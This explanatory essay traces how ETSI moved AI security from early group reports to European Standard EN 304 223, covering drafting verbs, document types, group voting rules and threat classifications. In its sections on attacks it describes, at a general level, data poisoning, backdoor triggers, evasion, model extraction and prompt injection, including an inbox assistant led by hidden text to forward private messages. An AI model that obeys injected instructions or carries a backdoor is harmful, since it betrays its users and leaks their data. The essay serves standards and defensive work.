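# Pre-standardisation in AI security: from group reports to formal standards

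## What is pre-standardisation, and what makes a document a standard?

Pre-standardisation is organised work that defines a problem, its terms and possible requirements before a standards body adopts a formal standard. Committees and temporary groups of engineers, officials and researchers do this work, mostly producing documents such as problem statements, glossaries, surveys of existing practice and draft specifications. New technologies need it most, because it is hard to agree on what suppliers must do without a shared understanding of the terms.

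AI security, the part of cybersecurity that protects AI models and systems, and their data, from attack, was in that position in 2019. That October, a new group met at ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. One of its first tasks was to define an AI threat. ETSI (2019) explained in a notice to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, that there was "no common understanding of what constitutes an attack on AI". Six years later, ETSI had a European Standard on the subject.

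### "Shall", "should" and "may"

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020), an early document from that work, describes in 24 pages how machine-learning systems can go wrong or come under attack, from data collection to later upgrades. Near the front, it lists verbs with fixed meanings: "should", "may", "need not", "will", "can" and some of their negatives. The later European Standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has the same list but adds "shall" and "shall not" at the top.

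The group left "shall" out of the 2020 document to follow ETSI's drafting rules. ETSI's secretariat supplies a verb list that depends on the type of document, because ETSI allows requirements in some types and not in others. Its advice to editors also rules out "has to" and "required to", so that nobody can introduce a requirement with different wording.

The exact meanings come from the drafting rules in the ETSI Directives, the institute's rulebook, where ETSI (2026) assigns one verb to each kind of statement. "Shall" marks a requirement from which no deviation is permitted. "Should" marks a recommendation: one course is preferable, but others remain open. "May" gives permission, while "can" only states that something is possible. ("Must" is banned except in quotations, which surprises most newcomers.)

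Two provisions on testing in the European Standard show the difference between "shall" and "should". Developers "shall" ensure that every model they release to operators or users has been tested as part of a security assessment. Developers and operators "should" use independent security testers. A company must therefore test its models to claim conformity with the standard, but it can use its own staff to do so. The drafters did not always choose their verbs consistently. One provision states that developers "can" make a log of changes to system prompts (the standing instructions that guide a model) available to operators and users. Under ETSI's own rules, "can" expresses ability, though the drafters probably meant permission.

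*Normative* text sets out what a supplier must meet to claim conformity, while *informative* text only explains or advises. A document with requirements nearly always contains both. In the European Standard, the numbered provisions are normative, and the introduction, scope and definitions are informative. All 25 of its references to outside publications are also informative, so a company needs no other document to claim conformity. The 2020 problem statement is entirely informative. It could include recommendations, because "should" was on its list of permitted words, but it set no requirements.

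In a standard, "shall" binds those who choose to claim conformity or who have accepted the standard in a contract. It does not have the force of law by itself, though legislation may add further obligations.

### Two senses of "normative"

The word "normative" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In ETSI's drafting rules, it describes text that contains requirements. In European policy, it often means "to do with official standards", a sense close to the French *norme* ("standard"). The European Commission's *Research and Standardization* (1998), a working document on research policy, uses "normative work" in the second sense when it compares the number of standards in different industries.

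A document can contain requirements without being a formal standard. In April 2025 ETSI published its baseline requirements for AI security as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223. A supplier could have claimed conformity with it that same month, but only the committee that drafted it had approved it. The document then went through a public enquiry and a vote by national standards organisations. The vote made it a formal standard, published in December as European Standard EN 304 223. Its history table lists the April specification as version 1.1.1 of the same document.

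Some definitions of "standard" are less strict. The World Trade Organization's definition, as quoted in ETSI's *Understanding standards*, covers technical specifications that a recognised standardising body has approved for repeated use and with which compliance is not mandatory. On a generous reading, this includes TS 104 223, since ETSI is a recognised body and one of its committees approved the document. ETSI's everyday usage is looser still. In *Getting to Know ETSI*, a presentation to the Internet Architecture Board, López (2025) gives a figure of over 60,000 published standards on one slide and more than 62,000 published documents on the next, so the first figure must include many documents that no national body voted on. In the same slides, though, "formal standards" refers only to the output of ETSI's standing committees. The narrow sense is the useful one here. A formal standard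 is a document that a recognised body has adopted through its full approval procedure, which in this case means a European Standard.

### The bodies and their documents

European law sorts standards by who adopted them, into international, European and national ones. The bodies that matter for AI security are these:

- ETSI is an independent non-profit organisation with over 900 members, and one of three standards bodies that the EU recognises.
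- CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, are the other two, and they work through national standards bodies.
- ISO and IEC are their worldwide counterparts, and the two run a joint committee on information technology, which includes AI.
- ITU-T is the arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, that issues telecommunications standards under the name "Recommendations".

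ETSI publishes several types of document. The table runs roughly from the least authority to the most.

| Document | Can it contain requirements? | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Group Report (GR) | No | The Industry Specification Group (ISG) that wrote it |
| Group Specification (GS) | Yes | The ISG that wrote it |
| Technical Report (TR) | No | The Technical Committee (TC) that wrote it |
| Technical Specification (TS) | Yes | The TC that wrote it |
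| European Standard (EN) | Yes | National standards organisations, by weighted vote after a public enquiry |
| Harmonised standard | Yes | National standards organisations, in the same way, after a request from the European Commission |

An ISG is a temporary group that also admits organisations outside ETSI's membership. A TC is a standing committee for members only, and unlike an ISG it can prepare European Standards.

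The order in the table is rough because it combines two scales, whether a document contains requirements and how many people outside the drafting group had to agree to it. A Group Specification can impose detailed requirements with only a single group's approval, while a Technical Report comes from a more permanent body but contains no requirements. Every Group Report and Group Specification also carries a disclaimer on its cover. The one on the 2020 problem statement limits the document to the views of the members who took part in the group, which fairly describes how much agreement it had.

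Groups usually publish early work as reports, which López describes as containing gap analysis, proposals and paths towards later specifications. Once a group has requirements to publish, ETSI prefers a Technical Specification where speed matters, and a European Standard where the document meets needs specific to Europe and national bodies have to adopt it. Requirements for emerging technologies must stay in Technical Specifications until they are "stable", even if the case for a European Standard is otherwise good, but the rule includes no test of stability. The AI security requirements entered the approval process for a European Standard five months after they first appeared as a specification, so they had been judged stable by then.

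ETSI also has an intermediate type, the ETSI Standard, on which its whole membership votes. ETSI did not publish the AI security requirements in this form. EN 304 223 is also not a harmonised standard. It went through ETSI's procedure for standards proposed by at least four members, not the separate procedure for standards requested by the Commission. This matters because following a harmonised standard gives a supplier a presumption of compliance with the relevant law, once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

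Document numbers help a reader trace a standard's origins. A specification that becomes a European Standard keeps its serial number, so TS 104 223 and EN 304 223 end in the same five digits. Group Reports are numbered separately, so the number of the problem statement, GR SAI 004, does not link it to later documents.

### Pre-normative research

Pre-standardisation is easy to confuse with pre-normative research, which produces evidence and methods that a standard will need, but no draft of the standard. In 1998, the European Commission defined pre-normative research as all the research and development needed to establish a standard, including demonstration projects, plus whatever is needed to implement the standard properly.

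One of its examples is a project that developed fire tests for sofas and other upholstered furniture from 1993 to 1995. Fires in such furniture killed many people every year, and a European fire safety standard needed a reliable way to measure how a seat burns. The Commission expected the results to help the standards bodies, who would still have to decide which test to adopt and what result counts as a pass. The same research programme, with the Commission's own research centre, also produced nearly 400 certified reference materials, which are samples with known properties that laboratories use to check their measurements.

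Some projects do both pre-normative research and pre-standardisation. CEN-CENELEC's *Addressing Research and Innovation in European Standardization activities and deliverables* (2020) recommends paying for pre-normative research through publicly funded research projects, especially in the science of measurement. It also suggests that those projects use a Workshop Agreement, a document that can be produced quickly, to "pre-standardize" a new topic. A Workshop Agreement is not a full standard and must not conflict with a European one, but it can become the source of a later standard. A project is doing research when it measures something, and it moves on to pre-standardisation when its members hold a workshop to write an agreement about it.

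Much research on AI security existed before any standards group met. The references in ETSI's problem statement include papers from 2015 on recovering private data from a model's answers, from 2016 on stealing a model through its public interface, and from 2018 on physical objects that fool image classifiers. These papers were written for other researchers and, judging by their titles, none was intended to lead to a standard. The ETSI group added a shared vocabulary, a list of threats, and later a judgement about which precautions to require of whom.

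### The attacks

A handful of attacks recur throughout this work. They differ mainly in when they happen and what the attacker is after.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants malicious examples in a model's training data, before or during training, so that the finished model performs badly or misbehaves in a chosen way. Developers who collect training data from the open web may discover the poisoning late or never. The ETSI standard therefore requires them to document where public training data came from and how they obtained it, and recommends that they record the address of each page and the time of collection. If someone later reports that a site had been poisoned, the developer can check whether the model was trained on its content.

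A backdoor is a hidden trigger inside a model. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, such as a particular sticker in a photograph or an odd phrase in a text, and then does what the attacker wants. Poisoning is a common way to plant one. Ordinary tests tend to miss backdoors because testers do not know what to look for.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and crafts an input that it gets wrong, often with changes too slight for a person to notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites altered images that made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs and sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes.

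Model extraction and model inversion both start from a model's answers. In extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the replies to work out how the model behaves or to build a copy of it. ETSI's 2020 document covered this under the heading "reverse engineering", and the 2025 standard gives rate limiting as an example of a control. In inversion, the attacker uses the outputs to infer sensitive facts about the people or documents the model learned from. In membership inference, a related attack, the attacker only wants to know whether a given record was in the training data. Even that can be damaging if the data came from, for example, a clinic for a stigmatised disease.

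Prompt injection affects generative models such as chatbots, which receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text, so an attacker can write text that the model treats as an instruction. The attacker either types it into the system (the direct form) or hides it in a web page, e-mail or file that the system later reads for someone else (the indirect form). An assistant asked to summarise an inbox might then forward private messages to a stranger.

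Prompt injection also shows most clearly how far the subject moved while the committees were working. The 2020 problem statement lists four attack types: poisoning, evasion, backdoors and reverse engineering. By 2025 Vassilev and colleagues were listing prompt injection as a threat to the availability, integrity and privacy of generative systems. The European Standard of that year names indirect prompt injection in its introduction as one of the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software, but does not define the term or use it in any provision. A supplier has to infer that it falls under the general requirement to design systems that withstand "adversarial AI attacks".

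Even the term "adversarial attack" is not quite settled. The standard defines it as manipulation of a model through specially crafted inputs, which sounds like evasion, but then classes data poisoning as one type of it. Poisoning affects training data, which does not fit the standard's definition of "input data" as the data for which a system calculates an output. In the NIST catalogue, "adversarial machine learning" covers the whole field, and the standard makes most sense if "adversarial attack" is read just as broadly.

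### The ETSI case in dates

The specification of baseline requirements came five and a half years after the first meeting and became a formal standard eight months later.

- **23 October 2019:** ETSI's Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence (ISG SAI) holds its first meeting.
- **December 2020:** The group publishes its problem statement, GR SAI 004.
- **4 December 2023:** A Technical Committee, TC SAI, meets for the first time and takes over the group's work. ETSI (2023) made the change in order to contribute directly to standardisation requests, the Commission's formal orders for standards.
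- **April 2025:** ETSI publishes the baseline requirements as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223.
- **8 December 2025:** ETSI adopts the European Standard, EN 304 223, at the end of a three-month approval process.
- **30 September 2026:** The deadline falls for national standards bodies to publish or endorse EN 304 223 and to withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

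## How is a pre-standardisation group set up, and how does it decide?

ETSI's principal role under its Statutes is "technical pre-standardization and standardization". For the early work on AI security, it used one of its temporary Industry Specification Groups (ISGs). Five organisations founded this group, ISG SAI, in the autumn of 2019, one more than required. In its launch announcement, ETSI listed them as BT and Telefónica, the British and Spanish telecoms operators; Huawei Technologies, the Chinese equipment maker; the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC); and Cadzow Communications, a British consultancy.

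### From proposal to first meeting

Any four organisations can propose an ISG if each is, or has applied to become, a Full or Associate member of ETSI, the two kinds of member with voting rights. They send a written proposal to the Director-General, who runs the institute, with an analysis of how the new group would overlap with existing work inside and outside ETSI. The Director-General consults ETSI's Board and its Operational Coordination Group, which helps decide which ETSI group handles each subject. The Director-General may then create the ISG without a vote of the membership. Notice of the first meeting must go out at least 30 days ahead.

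The founders also draft the group's terms of reference, which the Director-General must approve. Drafting the terms gives the founders a good deal of influence, because the terms set how the group will vote. ETSI's *ISG Terms of Reference Template* (2024) lists voting rules for the founders to choose from. Only the founders can vote during an opening "kick-off period", and they also choose how long it lasts.

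An ISG initially lasts up to two years from the first day of its first meeting. The Director-General can extend it by up to two years at a time, after reviewing its original objectives, its progress and its contribution to ETSI's wider work programme. The rules do not limit the number of extensions. ISG SAI ran for two terms, from October 2019 to the end of 2023.

These rules come from the current Directives, dated 1 September 2026, in which ETSI revised the clauses on creating, extending and ending ISGs. ISG SAI started under older rules, which are in the February 2020 edition. That edition's ISG clause already applied at the group's first meeting, since the list of amendments shows no change to it between the two dates. The older rules had the same outline but differed in several details.

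| | October 2019 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders needed | Four | Four |
| Longest first term | Two years | Two years |
| Whom the Director-General consults | The Board | The Board and the Operational Coordination Group |
| What ETSI members sign to take part | An agreement specific to the ISG | Nothing further |
| Chair's term of office | One year, unless the terms of reference set another | Up to two years, normally for no more than three terms in a row |
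| Voting rules | Those of ETSI's committees, unless the ISG's agreement sets others | Options that the founders choose in the terms of reference |

ISG SAI was still at work when ETSI abolished the separate agreement for its own members in December 2022 and limited chairs to three consecutive terms in June 2023.

The group chose its officers at its second meeting, in January 2020. ETSI (2020) announced Alex Leadbeater of BT as chair, Kate Reed of the NCSC as first vice-chair and Tieyan Li of Huawei as second vice-chair. In February 2023, ETSI (2023) reported that the group had elected Scott Cadzow of Cadzow Communications as chair at its seventeenth meeting. All four worked for founding organisations. The rules don't reserve these posts for founders, but a chair has to come from a Full or Associate member. The group held seventeen meetings in 40 months, or about one every ten or eleven weeks,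 which is fairly frequent given that most participants have other jobs.

### Members, participants and patents

A Full member is an organisation established in the area covered by CEPT, the European conference of postal and telecommunications administrations. That area is wider than the EU and includes the United Kingdom, so British organisations remained eligible when the UK left the EU a few days after ISG SAI's second meeting. Associate membership is for organisations that do not qualify for Full membership, in practice mostly those from outside Europe. Eligibility depends on where the member itself is established, not where its parent company is, so the European subsidiary of an American or Chinese company can apparently be a Full member.

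Everyone else can take part in an ISG without a vote. A company or university that does not belong to ETSI signs a Participant Agreement and may have to pay a fee for each plenary meeting, even if its delegate joins online. The same applies to Observers, a class of ETSI member with lower membership fees. Representatives of the European Commission may also attend and contribute. The chair can admit a guest for a short time if the guest has a legitimate interest in the work under discussion, and must explain any refusal in writing.

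A university laboratory that studies data poisoning could therefore send someone to propose text and argue for it without joining ETSI. To vote on the result it would have to become a member. (Universities can do so, and have their own membership category.)

Participants also have to accept ETSI's patent policy. Without such a policy, a company could steer a specification towards a technique it had patented and then charge everyone who followed the specification. ETSI asks members to disclose any patents that someone following a specification could not avoid using, and asks the owners to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Members are already bound by the policy, and non-members accept it when they sign the Participant Agreement.

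ETSI's patent rules treat a Group Specification as a Technical Specification, so the same patent duties apply even though its approval procedure is lighter. A Group Report contains no requirements, and nobody needs a licence to comply with one. Even so, a trade association that proposes text for a report must point out any patents, its own or its members', that could become essential if the group adopts the text. ETSI prescribes a common template for all contributions, partly so that patent examiners can find earlier descriptions of an idea.

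### One report, from proposal to publication

One of ISG SAI's first projects was a report on the data that developers use to train AI. In the launch announcement, ETSI said the report would summarise how developers obtain their data, review existing initiatives on data sharing, and analyse what standards would need to require to keep shared data intact and confidential. ETSI published it in August 2021 as *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security*, a 23-page Group Report.

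A document like this begins as a work item, an approved task to write it. Under the current rules, at least four members of the ISG must support the proposal, and they "should" then contribute to the work. The proposal sets out the document's title, type, technical scope and schedule, and names one person as rapporteur, who edits the text and answers technical questions about it. Each document needs its own work item, even if another covers the same subject.

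Once the ISG has adopted the work item, it appears in ETSI's work programme with the flag "new" until the end of the following month. During that time, any Full or Associate member, or any other interested ETSI group, can raise a substantial objection. The flag comes off at the end of the period even if an objection is still open. The objector then has to take the matter up with the ISG's chair and, if they cannot agree, with the Board.

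The rapporteur records the progress of the text in three stages:

1. An early draft will still change significantly, and the label warns engineers not to build anything from it.
2. A stable draft may still change, but the rapporteur expects no major technical changes.
3. A final draft fulfils the original scope, and the rapporteur foresees no further technical change before the ISG considers it for approval.

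These labels reflect one person's opinion of the text, but the group makes the decisions. If the ISG has set up a working group, that working group may endorse the draft before the ISG approves it. A work item that makes no progress for a year stops automatically, though four members can revive it.

After approval, the ISG has 14 days to send the document to ETSI's secretariat. The secretariat does not review the technical content, and publishes the document within 30 days if it follows the drafting rules. Publication should therefore take at most 44 days from approval. These limits were the same in 2019.

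A catalogue entry for the ETSI report on training data lists its completion date as 9 August 2021, ten days before it was due. This is weak evidence of punctuality, since an ISG can revise its own schedules. The report took about 22 months from the launch announcement. If the group and the secretariat kept to the time limits, at most about six weeks of that came after approval, and the rest was spent starting the work, writing the text and agreeing on it.

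### Consensus, and voting when it fails

An ISG has to try to reach consensus on every decision. In standards work, consensus usually means that nobody maintains a serious objection, even if not everyone agrees. Members must receive the draft agenda, including any documents up for approval, 30 days before a meeting. A chair who wants opinions sooner can hold a meeting where no decisions are made, which ETSI's *Chair's Guide* describes as a way to collect a "snapshot" of opinions from members and non-members.

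The chair can also seek consensus between meetings by circulating a proposal at least seven days in advance and then allowing at least seven days for comments. Non-members can take part, so someone without a vote can still object. The chair then decides based on the comments and objections. Anyone in the group can appeal the decision to the Director-General, but it stands during the appeal.

If the group cannot reach consensus, the chair may call a vote. Three choices the founders made in the terms of reference determine what happens next.

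A pre-standardisation group may allow every member to vote, or only those who attended at least two of the last three plenary meetings. The stricter version of this attendance rule counts only attendance in person.

Members of a pre-standardisation group may have one vote each, or their votes may be weighted by the class of membership contribution they pay. Weighting favours large companies. Under either system, companies in the same corporate group share a single vote.

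They also decide whether a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast or more than half. Abstentions do not count as votes cast. Under either option, a proposal that fails gets a second count of only the Full members' votes, and it passes if it reaches the threshold in that count.

Suppose that a group has chosen the 71% option with one vote each, and that 20 members vote as follows.

| | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
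|---|---|---|---|
| Full members | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Associate members | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| All | 13 | 7 | 65% |

The proposal receives 13 of 20 votes, or 65%, and fails the first count because it needs 71%. The chair then counts only the Full members, finds 10 of 12 in favour, and declares the proposal approved. The five Associate members who voted against it caused it to fail the first count but did not affect the outcome.

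The second count can pass a proposal that failed the first, but it cannot overturn one that passed. In this group, nine of the 12 Full members could carry a proposal against everyone else, because they make up 75% of the Full members, even though they hold only 45% of all votes. Even if all eight Associate members voted in favour, they would need seven Full members to join them, since 71% of 20 votes means at least 15.

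If the founders had chosen a simple majority, the 13 votes would have been enough at the first count. But seven Full members could also have passed a proposal against the other 13 voters, because seven is a majority of the 12 Full members.

So members established in Europe decide the outcome whenever they largely agree with each other, and non-European companies can vote but cannot veto the result. It is less clear how much this matters in an ISG, because most decisions should never reach a vote and large non-European companies may have European subsidiaries with Full membership.

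How ISG SAI would have voted is uncertain. Under the 2019 rules, it followed the procedures of ETSI's committees unless its own agreement set different ones, and that agreement does not appear to be public. ETSI gave an unweighted simple majority as an example of what an agreement could specify. Law Insider's *Authorized deviations from the ETSI Technical Working Procedures*, a collection of clauses from ISG agreements, suggests that some other ISGs wrote their own rules. In these, each member had one vote, founders could vote from the start, and members kept their voting rights only if they took part often enough. ISG SAI may well have done something similar, so the worked example may not describe how it decided.

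### The case for the form, and its cost

ETSI promotes ISGs mainly as fast and easy to join. When the form was new, an ETSI leaflet described it as "quick to establish" and stressed that only four members are needed to start a group. It added that non-members may attend, and that a new group can use ETSI's patent policy and support tools from the start instead of creating its own.

This openness matters for AI security because much of the early knowledge came from researchers with no connection to a telecoms standards body. A researcher's employer can join one group without committing itself to ETSI as a whole, though that doesn't mean these researchers actually took part.

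The claim about speed holds for setting up a group and for approving its documents. An ISG can approve a document by correspondence, after seven days' notice and a vote lasting as little as two days. But the report on training data shows that most of the time goes into producing a text people can agree on, which approval rules don't shorten.

The drawback is that very few people have to agree. ISG votes have no quorum. In the extreme case, the same four organisations could found a group, support a work item, write the document and vote it through, and ETSI would then publish it under its own name.

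Outsiders also have fewer chances to intervene in an ISG's documents than in a committee's. If one ETSI committee has a substantial objection to another's Technical Specification and the two cannot resolve it, the Board can interrupt the approval. Only the ISG that wrote a Group Report or Group Specification can interrupt its approval, so other ETSI groups have to raise their concerns when the work item first appears, before there is a text.

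ETSI supervises how the group runs, but this supervision does not include a separate review of the technical content. The chair must write a report of every meeting, including the decisions and a summary of the main discussions, and should make at least a draft available within 30 days. The Board and the General Assembly, in which all ETSI members sit, can ask for a progress report at any time. The Director-General can also close a group that is not active enough.

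This is why every ISG document has a disclaimer on its cover. Limited agreement is a small drawback for a document that surveys a problem, because readers can judge the survey for themselves. It matters more for a Group Specification, which can contain requirements.

### What an ISG may not work on

ETSI restricts the subjects of ISGs in two ways, in wording that has not changed since 2019. An ISG "shall not" deal with activities mandated by the European Commission or the European Free Trade Association, so it cannot write standards in response to a standardisation request. It also "should not" deal with issues such as health, safety, the environment, the public interest or consumers' basic legal and economic interests. As ETSI's documents use these verbs, the ban on mandated work is absolute, but a group with good reasons could take up a safety issue.

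The Directives give no reason for either limit in that clause. The likely reason is that governments and the public have a stake in these matters, so a few interested companies should not settle them by a quick vote among themselves.

AI security is hard to separate from safety and the public interest. For example, an attacker who poisons the training data of a system that reads medical scans can harm patients. A group can stay within the limit by describing the attack and the technical defences, and leaving others to decide how much risk is acceptable. By 2023, ISG SAI's leadership wanted to go further, in ways that tested the limits of an ISG's purpose. When Cadzow became chair, ETSI summarised his view that AI "cannot only be secure" but also has to be safe. He also wanted ETSI to address the challenges that the EU's forthcoming AI Act posed for standardisation.

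The ban on mandated work was the more serious obstacle. In October 2023, ETSI (2023) announced that the group had proposed to close and transfer its work to a new Technical Committee, which could contribute directly to standardisation requests. ETSI named three EU laws that might lead to such requests: the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components, and NIS2, a directive on the security of important services. The group's second term was about to end, but the Director-General could have extended it again. If the group had remained an ISG, however, it could not have worked on those requests.

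Before an ISG closes, it must publish or stop all its work items and propose another group to maintain its documents. If no group accepts them, their last versions remain publicly available, but nobody is responsible for updating them.

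## How was AI security turned into a problem that can be standardised?

In its 2019 notice to the Internet Engineering Task Force, ETSI said ISG SAI had divided its subject into three parts: protecting AI systems from attack, protecting other systems from attackers who use AI, and using AI to improve defences.

In the first part, AI is a component that needs defending, such as a model whose training data an attacker might poison. In the second, AI is the attacker's tool. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology* (2022), one of the group's later reports, gives the example of fraudsters who used voice-mimicking software to persuade an energy company employee to transfer $240,000. The third part covers tools such as software that monitors a system and raises an alarm when its behaviour changes unexpectedly.

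The three parts are roles that AI can play, and one product can belong to all three. A spam filter that learns from incoming e-mail is a defence that uses AI. A spammer who feeds it misleading messages is attacking AI, and is also using AI to attack if a language model writes those messages. The group's report on mitigation strategies (ETSI, 2021) gives spam filters, malware scanners, firewalls and intrusion detection systems, all defensive tools, as examples of where poisoning is a danger.

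The committee that took over in December 2023 has a remit with the original three parts and a fourth, "societal security and safety aspects of the use and application of AI", according to ETSI's web page *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*. ETSI gives no reason there for the addition. ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) Activity Report 2023* says only that the societal work will focus on protecting people at risk, such as possible targets of AI-generated content.

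The group covered its three parts unevenly. Of eight main reports it published from 2020 to 2023, five are mostly about protecting AI and one, on deepfakes, is mostly about AI as a weapon. None is mostly about AI as a defence, though at least two discuss it.

### The grid in the problem statement

At its first meeting, the group agreed to write the threat ontology, the report on training data and a report on security testing, but not the problem statement, GR SAI 004. In December 2019 the group was still discussing whether to adopt the problem statement, which was supposed to "define and prioritise potential AI threats along with recommended actions". The published version describes many threats but does not rank them. It comes closest to setting a priority when it describes training as the most critical phase, because training establishes how the system will behave.

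ETSI made AI security manageable by narrowing its scope. It defined AI as a system's ability to handle representations and procedures for tasks that would seem intelligent in a human. It noted that this was still very broad and limited the document to machine learning. It then reduced security to three properties that security engineers have long used. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access information. Integrity means that information and the methods for processing it are accurate and complete. Availability means that authorised users can use the system when they need it.

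Finally, they divided the life of a machine-learning system into eight stages and asked which of the three properties was at risk in each. They left out problems that machine learning shares with ordinary hardware and software. The grid below uses their entries, with an example for each.

| Stage | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | – | An attacker plants false data, or careless collection spoils the data | – |
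| Data curation | – | An attacker tampers with the labels | – |
| Model design | – | – | – |
| Software build | – | – | – |
| Training | An attacker adds synthetic examples that teach the model to leak its original training data | An attacker plants a backdoor | An attacker poisons the data so that the model gives wrong results |
| Testing | – | – | The tests miss inputs that later make the model fail |
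| Deployment | An attacker finds out whether a given record was in the training data | A few changed pixels make the model misidentify an image | Disguised malware gets past a detector and causes a denial of service |
| Upgrades | – | An update triggers a backdoor from the training phase | An attacker poisons the updated parameters |

Eleven of the 24 cells have an entry. A dash means that the drafters listed no danger specific to machine learning, though the stage may still be unsafe. For example, a thief who copies a dataset while a company is collecting it breaches confidentiality, but this is ordinary data theft.

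The columns overlap more than the grid suggests. Poisoning comes under integrity when the data is collected and under availability when the model is trained. In the mitigation report, ETSI mostly treats it as an attack on availability, because attackers who poison a spam filter usually try to cause so many errors that nobody can use it. The rows are more useful to someone writing a standard, because a requirement has to name someone who can carry it out, and different people collect data, train models and run them.

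Leaving the software build row empty was a little optimistic. ETSI's ontology report describes attackers who edit the code that trains a model. Ordinary precautions for software suppliers can deal with this, but the damage spreads everywhere the resulting model is deployed, not just to the machine that ran the code.

### Four types of attack, and few real cases

The problem statement sorts attacks into poisoning, evasion, backdoors and reverse engineering. In a poisoning attack, the attacker can corrupt the data, interfere with the learning algorithm, or replace the finished model with another one. Interference with the learning algorithm is a particular danger in federated learning, where several parties train models on their own data and combine the results, because one dishonest party can influence the combined model.

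Unlike poisoning or evasion, a backdoor needs the attacker to act twice, once during training and again when the model is in use. A model can also inherit a backdoor from another model used to train it.

Three months later, in the mitigation report, ETSI kept these types but split reverse engineering into model stealing and data extraction. This was an improvement because model stealing harms the company that owns the model, while data extraction can harm the people whose records were in the training data.

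The problem statement acknowledged that theoretical attacks of this kind had become plentiful, but that practical ones with enough motivation and impact were "less common". It suggested that many attacks had stayed in academic papers because attackers had no reason to carry them out.

Two of the six examples in the chapter on real-world cases concern evasion, by advertisers disguising adverts from ad-blockers and by malware authors disguising code from detection tools. The other four concern AI that imitates people's faces, handwriting, voices or conversation. None involves poisoning, a backdoor or a stolen model. The real-world evidence was therefore strongest for the use of AI as a weapon, although the grid covers attacks on AI.

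A better example of an attack on a working system appears in the document under "bias". In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot that talked to people on social networks, and within hours trolls had manipulated it into posting highly offensive messages. The document presents this as a way for bias to enter a system after deployment, but it looks a lot like poisoning by users.

Real cases were still scarce in 2023, when the group published a framework for proof-of-concept projects. SecurityWorldMarket's *Standards group sets out new reports on AI security guidelines* (2023) repeated ETSI's summary that real-world examples were "less common".

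### What makes a threat an AI threat?

The threat ontology, GR SAI 001, was meant to settle what counts as an attack on AI. The group published it in January 2022, 27 months after agreeing to write it and ten months after publishing the mitigation report, its survey of defences.

In information science, an ontology is a formal description of the things in a field and how they relate to each other. A taxonomy only sorts things into kinds. In ETSI's older taxonomy of security threats, for instance, forgery is a kind of manipulation and manipulation is a kind of threat. An ontology also allows relationships other than "is a", so it can express that an attacker may have to intercept some data before they can pose as someone else, which a taxonomy cannot easily do.

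Each statement in the ontology has a subject, a predicate and an object. The drafters' main worked example comes from ETSI's existing method of risk analysis:

- ThreatAgent **enacts** Threat
- Threat **is enacted by** ThreatAgent

The drafters then added AI to the same model. An AI system that attacks is a threat agent, and one that defends is a countermeasure. An AI system can also be an asset, meaning something that needs protection. Poisoning was already in the older taxonomy as a form of information corruption, which is a kind of manipulation, and they described its relationship to the data as "modifies". For example, a spammer who poisons a filter is a threat agent, the poisoning is the threat the spammer enacts, and it modifies an asset, the training data.

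The drafters had to add only one property, observation, which lets an AI attacker or defender see how its last attempt went and change its approach. The core relationships stayed the same, so ETSI could keep using its existing risk method.

That method calculates risk as the impact of an attack multiplied by its likelihood. Impact has a score from 1 to 3, and likelihood depends on the system knowledge, time, expertise, opportunity and equipment that an attack requires. According to ETSI, using AI does not change the impact of a successful attack, but it can make success more likely. If a program that writes convincing phishing e-mails doubles the likelihood of a single attack, the risk of that attack doubles too. The drafters also pointed out that total damage could grow much faster, because the same program can go after many more victims.

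The report is more informative about why AI systems are hard to defend:

- A conventional program contains its designers' decisions, while a model also contains what it learned from data, so the training data becomes something to attack.
- A tester cannot expect one correct output for each input, and small variations may hide an attacker's changes.
- Poisoning is hard to undo, because removing its effects usually means retraining the model with large amounts of reliable data.

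Other parts are less convincing. One clause offers an "alternative mathematical approach", which describes a field with a linear equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ + µ

Here Y is the field that the ontology describes, each X is a concept, each β is the relationship between that concept and the field, and µ stands for unknown concepts. ETSI offered the equation only as an illustration, but it loses the main advantage of an ontology, because a coefficient can show how strong a relationship is but not whether one thing attacks or protects another. The later specification, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions*, has no clause with this title.

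The most practical part of the report classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, which can be to make a model do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing or reveal the wrong thing. Evasion belongs to the first group, poisoning and backdoors to the second, and theft of the model or its training data to the third. This classification is easier to remember than the grid and can also cover attacks that nobody has named yet.

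The drafters limited the ontology mainly to "narrow" AI, software that performs specific, pre-defined tasks. They wrote that a single system that could learn or understand any task was "likely to be decades away at least". The limit soon became a problem, because ChatGPT came out ten months later and a general-purpose assistant has no single pre-defined task to secure.

### A catalogue of defences

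For the mitigation report, GR SAI 005, the group surveyed published research on defences and listed 96 references. It sorted the defences by the attack they address and by whether they change the model. The second distinction matters because an operator may have no way to alter a model that is already in use. (One sentence in the report seems to have this backwards. It states that where nobody can update a deployed model, defences that modify the model are the only ones possible.)

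| Attack | Defences that change the model | Defences that leave the model as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Improve the data, remove suspect data, block poisoning during training | Combine the outputs of several models |
| Backdoor | Improve or clean the data, find triggers in it, repair the model | Detect or disable triggers in inputs, detect backdoors |
| Evasion | Preprocess the data, harden the model, evaluate its robustness | Detect altered inputs, restore the input or output |
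| Model stealing | Embed a watermark that proves ownership | Limit queries, detect stealing, make outputs less precise, fingerprint the model |
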